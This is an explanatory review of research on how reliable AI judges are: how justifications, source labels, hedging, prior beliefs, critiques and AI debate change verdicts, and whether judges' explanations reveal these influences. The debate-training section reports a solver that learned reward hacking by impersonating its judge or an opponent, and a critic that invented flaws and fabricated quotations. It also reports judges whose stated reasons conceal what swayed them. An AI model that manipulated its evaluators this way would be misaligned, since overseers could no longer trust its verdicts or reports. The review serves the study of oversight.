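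Results varied widely between judges. With a plain justification, InternVL3.5-8B accepted 90% of wrong answers when it had the real image and 88% when it had a blank one. It accepted 95% of right answers in both cases, so the image no longer helped it tell right answers from wrong ones. Qwen3-VL-32B, by contrast, rejected more than 80% of all answers when the image was blank, with or without a justification.

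*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) found a similar range among 26 models. Each model scored responses from 1 to 10, first with the image and then with a black one, and the researchers measured the drop as a share of the largest possible drop, so a fall from 9 to 5 counts as 0.5. The average was 0.29. GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.05 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.19, even with high reasoning effort, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.68 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.91. Weak sensitivity to images is therefore common but not universal. Zou and colleagues observed it in GPT-4o, whose agreement with people fell by only one to three points when they removed the picture.

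A judge may follow the text without undervaluing the image. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) distinguish between the strength of the evidence a model gets from a source and the model's bias towards that source. In their account, a model can give visual evidence more weight than the text and still follow the text, if it extracts little from the image and the text is emphatic. This could explain many of the changed verdicts on JUPE's main set, where judges often misread the images, but it is a poor explanation for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's mistakes on the easy questions.

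### The two exceptions

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw plausible explanations. Size and skill at reading images don't explain either result. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Luna as the cheapest model in its series, and Luna answered only 47% of the main questions correctly, below the judges' average. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 65% correctly, but Gemini 3 Flash answered 74% correctly and still became more lenient.

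The content of the explanations made little difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its criterion rose by 0.11 or 0.12 with justifications, chains, persuasion and vacuous text alike, and mismatched text affected it less than it did any other judge. This protects it from bad explanations, but presumably also means it would gain little from good ones. It may have resisted because it had more opportunity to reason. The researchers set every proprietary judge to its lowest available reasoning level, which was "low" for Gemini 3.1 Pro, "minimal" for the other Gemini models and none for the GPT models.

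Luna's result looks more like the effect of an informative rationale, since Luna accepted fewer wrong answers and more right ones. Its d' rose by 0.50 with plain justifications. But it also rose by 0.29 with vacuous text, which contains no information about the answer, so over half of the gain may not come from the reasons given. Luna also started with a d' of only about 0.2, and with 180 answers the margin of error on such an estimate is roughly ±0.4.

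Luna's advantage held when Gemini 3 Flash wrote the justifications for the same answers, but not on a new set of questions about objects in everyday scenes. On that set, justifications raised Luna's acceptance of wrong answers from 25% to 29%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's acceptance rose from 7.5% to 9.2%, a difference of two answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro is therefore the more convincing exception of the two, but because explanations hardly affect it, not because it uses them well.

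### Other writers and questions, and what the benchmark leaves open

GPT-5.4 mini wrote the explanations behind most of the main results, but the leniency does not seem specific to its style. When Gemini 3 Flash rewrote the plain justifications, the rate at which judges rejected wrong answers fell by 12.4 points, compared with 12.7 for GPT-5.4 mini's versions, and largely the same judges were affected most. In a smaller test with eight judges, Gemini 3 Flash wrote both the answers and the reasoning, and the rejection rate again fell by about 13 points.

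The everyday-scene questions used new images and explanations by Grok 4.6. The 12 judges were much better at these questions, rejecting 73% of wrong answers without help and 57.5% with plain justifications. Drawing a red box around the object named in the answer lowered this to 50.3%, although a box around the wrong object shows only that the object exists. Even here, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Pro each lost at most about four points, while the open judges lost 20 points.

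Changing the rating scale made little difference, but merging the explanation and answer into one response made the six open judges tested even more lenient. Their average rating of wrong answers rose by 20 to 23 points, compared with about 14 when the explanation and answer were separate. Prompts telling judges to be careful restored only some of the lost rejections.

The main set has only 96 wrong answers, so each counts for about one percentage point, and small differences between individual judges mean little. Some labels may also be mistaken. Human reviewers agreed with the official answer for 93% of a sample of 59 items. Qwen3-VL-32B, itself one of the judges, labeled the answers that simple matching rules could not classify as right or wrong.

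The choice of questions and the low reasoning settings matter more for anyone who uses a proprietary judge. The main set kept only questions that GPT-5.4 had solved with extended thinking. With reasoning switched off, as it was during judging, GPT-5.4 solved only 59% of them. The images contained the information, but the judge's settings kept it from extracting much of it.

Cai and colleagues tested step-by-step reasoning only on six open judges. Even with reasoning, these judges rated wrong answers 10 to 12 points higher on the four-label scale when the answers came with explanations. Lee and colleagues found that reasoning made most models more sensitive to a missing image, including Claude Opus 4.5, whose score rose from 0.54 to 0.68. A strong judge with reasoning on might therefore resist plausible explanations much better than JUPE's averages suggest, but JUPE does not test this.

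## Do source labels, confident wording and prior beliefs sway a judge, and does it say so?

Persuasive rhetoric made no measurable difference in Cai and colleagues' benchmark, but three other things can change a judge's verdict: who the judge believes wrote the rationale, how confident the wording is, and whether the judge already agrees with the conclusion. Researchers have varied each of these while keeping the substance of the text the same. The judges' own explanations don't reliably show when one of them has changed the verdict.

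### Labels for source, date and author

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six judges to choose the better of two texts and give a brief reason. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit explanations of factual questions, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. Below the texts, the prompt gave each one an invented label, for example that a human wrote the first and a language model wrote the second. The judge then saw the same pair with the labels swapped.

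The verdict shift rate measures how much the labels sway the judge. Suppose a judge picks the first story in 60% of pairs when that story is labeled human-written and the other machine-written, and in 44% when the labels are swapped. The verdict shift rate is the difference, 16 points. Changes in opposite directions cancel out, so at least 16% of the verdicts changed. The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of the judge's written reasons that mention the label.

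The table gives the results for stories. Each cell has the verdict shift in points, then the cue acknowledgment rate.

| Judge | "2025" over "1950" | "Human" over "language model" | "Educated" over "uneducated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16, 0% | 16, 0% | 8, 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9, 1% | 7, 0% | 19, 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31, 0% | 45, 1.5% | 35, 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29, 5% | 25, 0% | 74, 13% |
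| Claude 3 Haiku | 71, 0% | 25, 0% | 65, 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14, 0% | 11, 0% | 46, 5.5% |

The average shift across all the labels was about 23 points for stories and 18 for factual answers. Gender and ethnicity labels had only small effects, with no consistent direction.

Marioriyad and colleagues treat every label as irrelevant, which is too strict for factual questions. If experts are right more often than other people, the label "expert" is evidence that an answer is right, and a judge that can't check the answer has some reason to rely on it. On ELI5, GPT-4o's verdicts shifted by 18 points towards an "expert" source over an "unknown" one, and by 7 points towards a "human" source over an "unknown" one, so it at least gave "expert" more weight than "human", as it should. Claude 3 Haiku's treatment of stories is much harder to defend, because it could read both stories and a date of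 1950 is no reason to think a story is badly written.

Labels also sway people, but less than they sway models. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial anecdote in many styles, and had GPT-4 write a version in each style. They asked 556 people and 13 models to choose the passage that better matched the style. The models picked GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with correct labels and 64.1% with the labels reversed. Reversing the labels thus shifted the models' choices by 34.3 points, and the people's by 13.7. The models showed a similar bias when the labels read "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human", so Queneau's fame doesn't explain it.

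Newer judges also respond to labels. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judges scored sets of 20 story ingredients that models had picked from a fixed list, so writing style could not reveal who picked them. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average score was about 4.9 when the prompt called the set "your own selection" and 4.5 when it credited "another language model". The set's true source had almost no effect on the score.

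A source label can mislead a judge more when it comes with a verdict. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied judges that can run code and query databases to check whether an AI agent has completed a task. They added a one-sentence note claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite of the verdict the judge gave without the note. The note gave no reasons, yet it overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task.

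For Claude Sonnet 4.6, attributing the note to an expert had the largest effect, and attributing it to an earlier LLM judge had the smallest. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as filler text of the same length, so the source mattered mainly by making a claim more influential.

Sonnet followed true notes more often than false ones. The note always contradicted the judge's first verdict, so it was true whenever that verdict was wrong. Sonnet changed 30% of its wrong verdicts and 18% of its right ones. This may be because Sonnet was less sure of the verdicts it had got wrong, but Brown and colleagues attribute about a third of the corrections to a useful check that the judge had previously skipped.

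### Confident and hesitant wording

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "very confidently" to right and wrong answers alike, so a hesitant tone was no reason to trust an answer less. Outside such a test it might be, since a well-calibrated model should hedge more when it is likely to be wrong. The judges also had the reference answer, so they didn't need to judge correctness from tone.

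The table shows acceptance rates for GPT-4's 844 right and 156 wrong answers to factual questions. Each cell gives the rates for plain, confident and hesitant wording, in that order.

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95%, 90%, 48% | 53%, 38%, 13% |
| Llama 3 70B | 95%, 94%, 92% | 32%, 26%, 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83%, 78%, 77% | 15%, 9%, 10% |
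| GPT-4 Turbo | 87%, 87%, 89% | 8%, 9%, 12% |
| GPT-4o | 93%, 91%, 74% | 18%, 17%, 11% |

Hesitant wording made four of the five judges stricter, and confident wording did not make any of them clearly more lenient. GPT-4o also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its d' fell from about 2.4 to 1.8, because it rejected many more right answers and only a few more wrong ones. One possible reason is that an answer beginning "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" could look like a refusal. Hesitant wording barely changed the accuracy of human judges, who agreed with the correct labels on 87.3% of a sample with plain wording and 87.0% with hesitant wording.

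Hedging can reverse a comparison between models. Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's responses to those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's responses. Training a model on such verdicts would teach it not to express its uncertainty.

In Brown and colleagues' study, somebody else's verdict swayed the judge more when it was worded confidently. A note saying that the agent had "definitely" made a certain kind of error moved Sonnet most, and the effect shrank with "likely", then "appears", then "might". Even when a reviewer admitted to having "only skimmed" the work, the remark reversed about one in ten correct verdicts. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Can You Trick the Grader?* that persuasive wording raised the grades LLM judges gave to wrong mathematics solutions by up to about 8%.

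### Claims the judge already believes

Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, asked models to rate how persuasive arguments were from 1 to 7. One model gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" a 6, praising the second for its "reliance on evidence". Neither sentence contains evidence, and human raters gave both a 1.

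The researchers built two datasets to study this. ConvinceQA has 27,756 arguments about 1,263 claims, with matched arguments for opposite positions. The claims are opinions, misinformation or harmful statements such as stereotypes. RevealQA has 2,947 pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they describe, such as "Atheists are moral" and "Jews are moral". A model that refuses to say which group is more moral may still rate one sentence as more persuasive. GPT-4o mini gave the two example sentences a 5 and a 2.

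Zahraei and colleagues tested 15 models, and all of them favoured claims that fitted their training. With one prompt, the models scored the denial of a harmful claim above the claim itself, by an average of 0.8 points for Qwen3-4B to 2.6 for Aya Expanse 8B. The researchers also report that models scored a bare assertion that fitted their training above a well-made argument for the other side, even when told to judge only the rhetoric. None of the four prompts they tried solved the problem for harmful claims and misinformation.

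The bias may arise because true claims really are more persuasive. To separate belief from truth, the researchers trained OLMo 3 7B on 1,002 documents praising Dr Soriel Anvik, an invented person about whom nothing is true or false. Its rating for "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6. On average, its ratings rose by about 1.2 points for short positive claims about him and fell by about 1.1 for strong arguments against him. Training on critical documents had the reverse effect. This shows that a belief can cause the bias even when truth plays no part. It doesn't show how strong the effect of ordinary beliefs is, because the model went through the documents at least 40 times.

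The evidence on preference training comes from Tulu 3, an open model whose developers released versions from three stages of training. In the first stage, the model imitates example responses. In the second, direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. In the third, it is rewarded for answers that a program can check. For misinformation, the gap rose from 2.44 points after the first stage to 3.29 after DPO, then fell to 3.14 after the third. For harmful claims, it rose from 1.97 to 2.44, then fell to 2.38.

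Most of the bias was therefore present before preference training, which then made it about a quarter to a third larger. Zahraei and colleagues blame the training data rather than the method, but each stage changed both, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The gap would also widen if the model had merely learned to use the ends of the scale more.

A judge of correctness may legitimately use its prior beliefs, but it should not count them twice. If it is 80% sure of an answer and reads an empty defence of it, it should stay at 80%. If it mistakes its agreement for the quality of the defence and gives the defence a likelihood ratio of 3, it ends up 92% sure. The same mistake may lead it to dismiss a sound argument for a surprising answer, which is where a rationale could help it most. Zahraei and colleagues did not test this in judges of correctness, but they found the bias in essay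 marking. GPT-4o mini scored well-written essays 2.8 points lower when they argued for a harmful conclusion, although their structure was identical.

### Does the judge's explanation reveal the influence?

Judges rarely mentioned the labels in Marioriyad and colleagues' experiments, even when the labels had a large effect. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier study by three of the same researchers, judges never acknowledged the cues. The prompt for factual answers asked for a brief reason and told judges to consider correctness and clarity, so a judge that wrote only about those may have been following instructions rather than concealing what influenced it.

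A mention doesn't prove influence either. On ELI5, Qwen3 235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons and the date in 57%, so someone reading them would have thought the two labels about equally important. But the ethnicity label shifted its verdicts by only 3 points, while the date shifted them by 32.

The reasons judges give can be true and still leave the cause of a verdict unclear. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), a study of hiring evaluations, reports that Llama 3.1 8B gave the lowest score to a job candidate who said "I try to take it constructively" about feedback from teammates. The judge cited a lack of detail. The answer was short, so we can't tell from this reason whether the tentative phrasing also lowered the score. Haverals and Martin found that evaluators reversed their criteria, treating the same feature of a passage as a strength or a weakness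 depending on its supposed author.

Sometimes a judge's explanation contains the right assessment but its verdict contradicts it. Zahraei and colleagues examined the reasoning behind bare assertions that scored 5 or more. In 88% of cases, the model identified the lack of evidence but still gave the argument a high score, often because the claim was generally accepted. Brown and colleagues found the same pattern in 75% of the correct verdicts that Claude Opus 4.7 abandoned and 67% of those that Sonnet 4.6 abandoned. The judge checked the work and reached the right conclusion, then gave a verdict that followed the note instead. Both percentages are approximate because three language models sorted the cases. Explanations like these are useful to an auditor because they make the contradiction visible.

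Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether labels change both rankings and stated reasons. In the main experiment, five small open judges compared two summaries of the same document. One language model had written both as paraphrases of each other, and when two people checked 100 pairs, they found no clear winner in more than 90. The judges saw each pair under five conditions:

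- **Blind:** no labels.
- **Truth:** summary 1 has the label "LLM", and summary 2 a label for older, non-LLM software.
- **Flip:** the same labels, reversed.
- **Placebo:** official-looking labels that carry no information.
- **Reveal-After:** the judge gives a verdict with the Flip labels, then sees the Truth labels and may change it.

An LLM wrote both summaries, so the names describe the study's design rather than who actually wrote them. The table shows how often each judge chose summary 1 with a basic prompt and how often it changed its verdict in Reveal-After.

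| Judge | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo | Changed after reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 100% | 80% | 96% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 86% | 76% | 68% | 78% |
| Mistral 7B | 55% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46% | 75% | 75% | 23% | 83% |
| Zephyr 7B | 51% | 100% | 100% | 92% | 82% |

Labels changed the rankings, but the judges do not seem to have responded to what the labels meant. A judge that preferred LLM summaries should have switched to summary 2 when the labels were reversed, and none did. The paper's main text reports almost no movement towards the reversed labels under the basic prompt, but its appendix describes the same counts as strong anchoring. In a further test with identical summaries, the judges called a tie at least 97% of the time, whatever the labels.

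The last column is also hard to explain as the judge following the labels. Mistral always chose summary 1 when the Truth labels were there from the start, but switched away from it in 76% of cases when they came as a correction. It was apparently reacting to the correction itself. Requiring the judge to record its evidence before choosing reduced such changes to between 5% and 22%.

The judges' explanations changed even when their verdicts did not. Tapwal and colleagues report an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 between explanations with and without labels, where 0 means identical and 1 means opposite. That distance is implausibly large for two texts about the same summaries, so the figure may actually be the share of explanations that changed noticeably. Placebo labels also led to large rewrites, so much of the change may come from altering the prompt at all. The share of explanations whose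 language leaned towards the label is more informative. It was about 43% for Mistral, 25% to 35% for Llama, and at most 10% for the other three models.

The researchers also rewrote one summary in a more assertive tone without changing its facts. With the basic prompt, this moved only 4% to 11% of verdicts towards the assertive version. Yet about half to two-thirds of the explanations echoed the assertive tone, so explanations can also overstate a cue's influence.

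A judge's stated confidence is no better as a warning. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) challenged GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini after they gave a verdict. The judges almost never changed their verdicts when simply asked again, but they often did when challenged. They always rated their confidence at least 70 out of 100, even for verdicts they later reversed. Their new justifications had little in common with the old ones, with an average overlap of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some difference is natural, since arguing for the other answer requires different reasons. But a judge that had found a mistake in its first argument would be expected to correct that argument, and these judges mostly wrote a new one.

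## Do critiques and opposing arguments help more than a one-sided defence?

Judges that abandon a verdict when challenged might do better if they saw the objections before deciding. Researchers have given judges critiques of an answer, arguments for and against it, and debates between two models. Verdicts improved in several of these experiments, but adding an opposing argument is not enough by itself. Verdicts improved most clearly when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims.

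### Why an objection could be worth more than a defence

If someone is told to defend an answer, the fact that they produce a defence is no evidence that the answer is right. Likewise, an objection's existence is no evidence against the answer if the critic was told to find fault with everything. A critique can still be more useful than a defence because of what it contains. Someone defending a computer program has to argue that it handles every possible input, while a critic needs only one input on which it fails, and the judge can trace that input through the code. A defender can also leave out the weakest step, which a critic will look for.

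Suppose a critic objects to every answer. It finds a real error in 70% of the wrong ones, and its other objections are invented, which the judge can discover by checking. A judge that starts at even odds can reject the answer if it confirms the error. If it finds that the objection is invented, the odds that the answer is right rise to 1 to 0.3, a probability of 77%. A judge that doesn't check learns nothing, because the critic objects whether or not the answer is right. If it trusts the objections, it will reject right answers along with wrong ones.

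### Arguments written to order for both sides

In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested how such arguments affect ratings. They took 50 questions each from Social IQa and CommonsenseQA, and used the correct answer and one wrong answer, called a distractor, for each. For each answer, GPT-4o wrote two sentences arguing that it was plausible and two arguing that it was implausible. Its instructions were to take the assigned side "no matter what" and to be as creative as necessary.

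One question is where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer is "bedroom". The argument for this answer is that a bedroom is private, while the argument against it is that a bedroom is a communal space that many households share.

People and 17 language models rated the answers from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Five people rated each answer in each condition with arguments, giving 3,000 new human ratings. The table shows the change in mean rating compared with no arguments, first for correct answers and then for distractors.

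| Raters and questions | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, Social IQa | −0.26, +0.47 | −1.39, −0.49 | −0.75, +0.05 |
| People, CommonsenseQA | −0.44, +0.45 | −1.08, −0.45 | −0.65, −0.17 |
| OpenAI models, Social IQa | +0.26, +0.88 | −1.70, −0.74 | −0.60, +0.16 |
| OpenAI models, CommonsenseQA | +0.25, +1.03 | −1.74, −0.76 | −0.54, +0.25 |
| Other models, Social IQa | +0.42, +0.82 | −1.09, −0.45 | −0.32, +0.22 |
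| Other models, CommonsenseQA | +0.31, +0.92 | −1.21, −0.47 | −0.36, +0.30 |

The gap between correct answers and distractors narrowed in every case. With both arguments, it fell from 1.77 to 0.97 points for people on Social IQa, and from 2.06 to 1.27 for OpenAI's models on CommonsenseQA. For the models, the gap was no wider with both arguments than with only the argument in favour. Only people on CommonsenseQA clearly kept a wider gap with both arguments (1.46 points) than with the argument in favour alone (1.05).

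The two-sided text mostly pulled the models' ratings towards the middle. Correct answers lost up to 0.6 points, distractors gained up to 0.3, and the overall average hardly moved. People, by contrast, marked down the correct answers by about 0.7 points and left the distractors roughly where they were.

Showing that discrimination got worse would require the individual ratings, because the gap between averages can narrow without it. Some of the change may also reflect different raters, since the human ratings without arguments came from an earlier study. Still, nothing in these results suggests that two-sided text improved discrimination. This is unsurprising because the arguments contained no new facts.

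Oddly, reading an argument for a correct answer lowered people's ratings of it. Palta and colleagues suggest that people took a defence of something obvious as a hint that it was only plausible. The models' ratings of correct answers did not fall in this way on average.

### Explanations for people who cannot solve the problem

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested two-sided explanations on questions with definite answers. They recruited high-school graduates, 25 for each type of explanation, to judge whether DeepSeek R1 had correctly answered problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned $3 plus $0.25 for each correct judgement. DeepSeek V3 wrote the justifications and the two-sided explanations after R1 had answered.

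The main measure is false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Someone who could not tell right answers from wrong ones would score about 50%. The last column of the table is calculated from the acceptance rates.

| Text shown with the answer | False trust | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | 54% | 60% | 0.16 |
| R1's reasoning chain | 41.9% | 54% | 75% | 0.57 |
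| Summary of the chain | 43.6% | 51% | 66% | 0.39 |
| Justification | 43.9% | 58% | 74% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 40.9% | 47% | 68% | 0.54 |

Palod and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that chains and justifications persuade without informing, and that only the two-sided explanation improved discrimination. False trust was highest with no explanation. The reasoning chain raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points without raising acceptance of wrong ones, and its discrimination score (d') was as high as that of the two-sided text. Even the summary raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones.

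Justifications and chains made people more lenient, lowering the criterion, c, from about −0.2 to −0.4, while the two-sided text left it unchanged. People who read both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, which is an advantage if accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. Still, the drop from 54% to 47% is small, and each d' has a margin of error of at least ±0.35, so a study of this size cannot rank the explanations reliably.

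The benefit may depend on whether the reader can follow the objection. Among participants who thought they could solve a problem given more time, accuracy was 47% with no explanation and 64% with both sides. Among those who said they could not solve it, accuracy was 47% with no explanation, 57% with both sides and 59% with the reasoning chain. These subgroups are even smaller, so the results are only suggestive.

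An earlier and larger study, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), found no overall benefit. Its 192 participants answered hard questions after talking to GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right. Half of them first read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong, but not more accurate overall. GPT-4 had answered 75% of the questions correctly, so a gain of six points on the rest would add only 1.5 points to the total, and a loss of two points on the questions it got right would cancel that gain. Reading both sides might therefore make people defer to GPT-4 less often without helping them judge when they should.

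### Debate and consultancy

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks an answer. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Researchers often assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that always agrees with the adviser is right half the time. In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to defend. If the adviser is usually right, its choice is itself evidence, which makes open consultancy harder for debate to beat.

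The best-known positive result relied on debaters having evidence that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues asked questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Model judges were right 76% of the time with debate and 48% without it, while human judges were right 88% and 60% of the time. Debaters in such experiments can support their claims with verified quotations, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The Khan experiments also tested consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Recchia and colleagues note that judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, so their accuracy fell as the advisers improved. In an earlier experiment with human judges and advisers, many of the judges' mistakes arose because the adviser obscured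 the relevant evidence, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026).

In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues ran tests that included mathematics, coding and logic problems the judge could read in full. Debate still tended to beat consultancy in which the consultant was assigned a side, but by a smaller margin, and it did not consistently beat a judge that answered the question on its own. Some of debate's earlier success evidently came from giving the judge facts it lacked.

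Results from 2025 and 2026 are still mixed. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate beat consultancy for all five types of judge it compared. GPT-4o reached 69.8% accuracy with debate, and models playing people with particular backgrounds reached 78.5% when the debaters knew those backgrounds.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people and eight models. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn, and neither debater had evidence that the judge couldn't see.

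People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while with consultancy it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement within the debate group is statistically significant, but that group started well below chance and so had more room to recover. The two groups finished about nine points apart, and with only 80 to 90 people in each, that gap could easily be noise. The case for debate over consultancy is therefore weaker than the opposite trends make it look.

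The model judges already answered most questions correctly before debate, and debate had mixed effects on them. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 93% to 96%, though only GPT-5.2's gain was significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o barely changed. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85% to 79% with debate and from 84% to 77% with consultancy. All three small open models got worse, and Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%, no better than guessing.

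Judges also received a prompt containing a true or false general belief about each topic. Debate made Sonnet follow that belief more closely. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when the belief was true and fell from 13% to 8% when it was false. Consultancy had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% when the belief was true and raising it from 11% to 21% when it was false. A debate supplies plausible-sounding arguments for either position, so a biased judge can find support for what it already thinks. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, improving from 4% to 20% when it started with a false belief. Beliefs assigned in a prompt may not work like those that models acquire in training.

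### Does the truth have an advantage?

Debate can only work as intended if true positions are easier to argue for than false ones. The original 2018 proposal assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, but Carro and colleagues found some evidence against this. They had panels of three judges discuss a debate and then vote again. When all three were copies of Sonnet, a judge that alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge that alone had the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. With three different models, the pattern reversed (18.7% and 25.8%). Perhaps copies of one model tend to find the same bad arguments convincing.

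*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) studied conversations in which language models tried to change people's minds. True and false positions were equally persuasive when the listener was unsure. False positions were less persuasive only when the listener was already confident of the truth. This fits the idea that listeners need something to check an argument against. It is also a problem for oversight, because a judge needs help most when it is unsure. Carro's participants showed the opposite tendency, with less confident people gaining about four points more from debate, but the difference was not significant.

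The debaters' own beliefs may also matter. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that debaters argue more persuasively for positions they hold. If so, a debating model will usually argue the true side better on questions it gets right, but on questions it gets wrong it will argue the false side better, and the judge is likely to make the same mistake.

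### Critics that invent flaws

Early experiments with critiques used human evaluators. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024) found that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries and code, although the models sometimes made up problems.

A critique can sound expert even when the flaw it describes is invented. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) gives the example of a geometry problem whose correct answer was 17 circles. A reviewing model objected that the circles could not all be distinct, citing the nine-point circle, a real theorem about triangles that did not apply. The answering model accepted the objection and changed its answer to 7. The weakest reviewer in the study often made the reverse mistake, restating a wrong solution in polished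 language and approving it. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common either mistake is.

*PatRe* (2026) reports that models acting as patent examiners also find too much fault, rejecting a very high share of the applications that deserved approval. The same models were much better at defending applications than at examining them. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-27B scored above 8 for their rebuttals but struggled to exceed 4.5 for their examinations. Another language model gave these scores, and fluent advocacy may have swayed it. Even so, the results give reason to doubt that a critic will outargue a defender, since finding a genuine defect seems harder than mounting a defence.

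A critic has more incentive to invent flaws when it is rewarded in training for convincing the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one Gemini model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

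Without a critic, the solver learned to manipulate the judge. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or an opponent. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer and the solver kept its accuracy gains. Its best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward was based on the correct answers. The two-point improvement is small, but avoiding the later collapse is valuable when nobody can measure accuracy to decide when to stop training.

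The critic provided this protection even though it was biased. Its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded anything, because objecting brought it more reward. Some of its objections identified steps the solver had skipped, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, even when the solver's answer was right. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error.

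Confident bluffing worked best on a judge that could not check the critic's claims. When Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and limited it to fewer than 50 words, the critic routinely made up quotations from the solution, used bold and capitals for emphasis, and easily swayed the verdict. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable again, although the solver also resorted to capitals and accusations. A reply did not help the stronger judge.

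Kenton and colleagues also describe a parallel experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. Kenton's team suspects that debate training will produce this result by default unless designers restrict the players. A further test shows why honest critics may struggle to compete. One model learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but another that had to convince the judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly.

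### When does a critique help?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gives the most direct answer so far. The critic could agree or disagree with the proposed answer, so its position carried information that an assigned position would not. The researchers compared this setup with open consultancy, in which the answering model chose its own answer and defended it unopposed. The judge could see the whole problem, which was either a programming task or an ARC puzzle.

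The critic helped in three of the five pairings of debater and judge:

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | ARC | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

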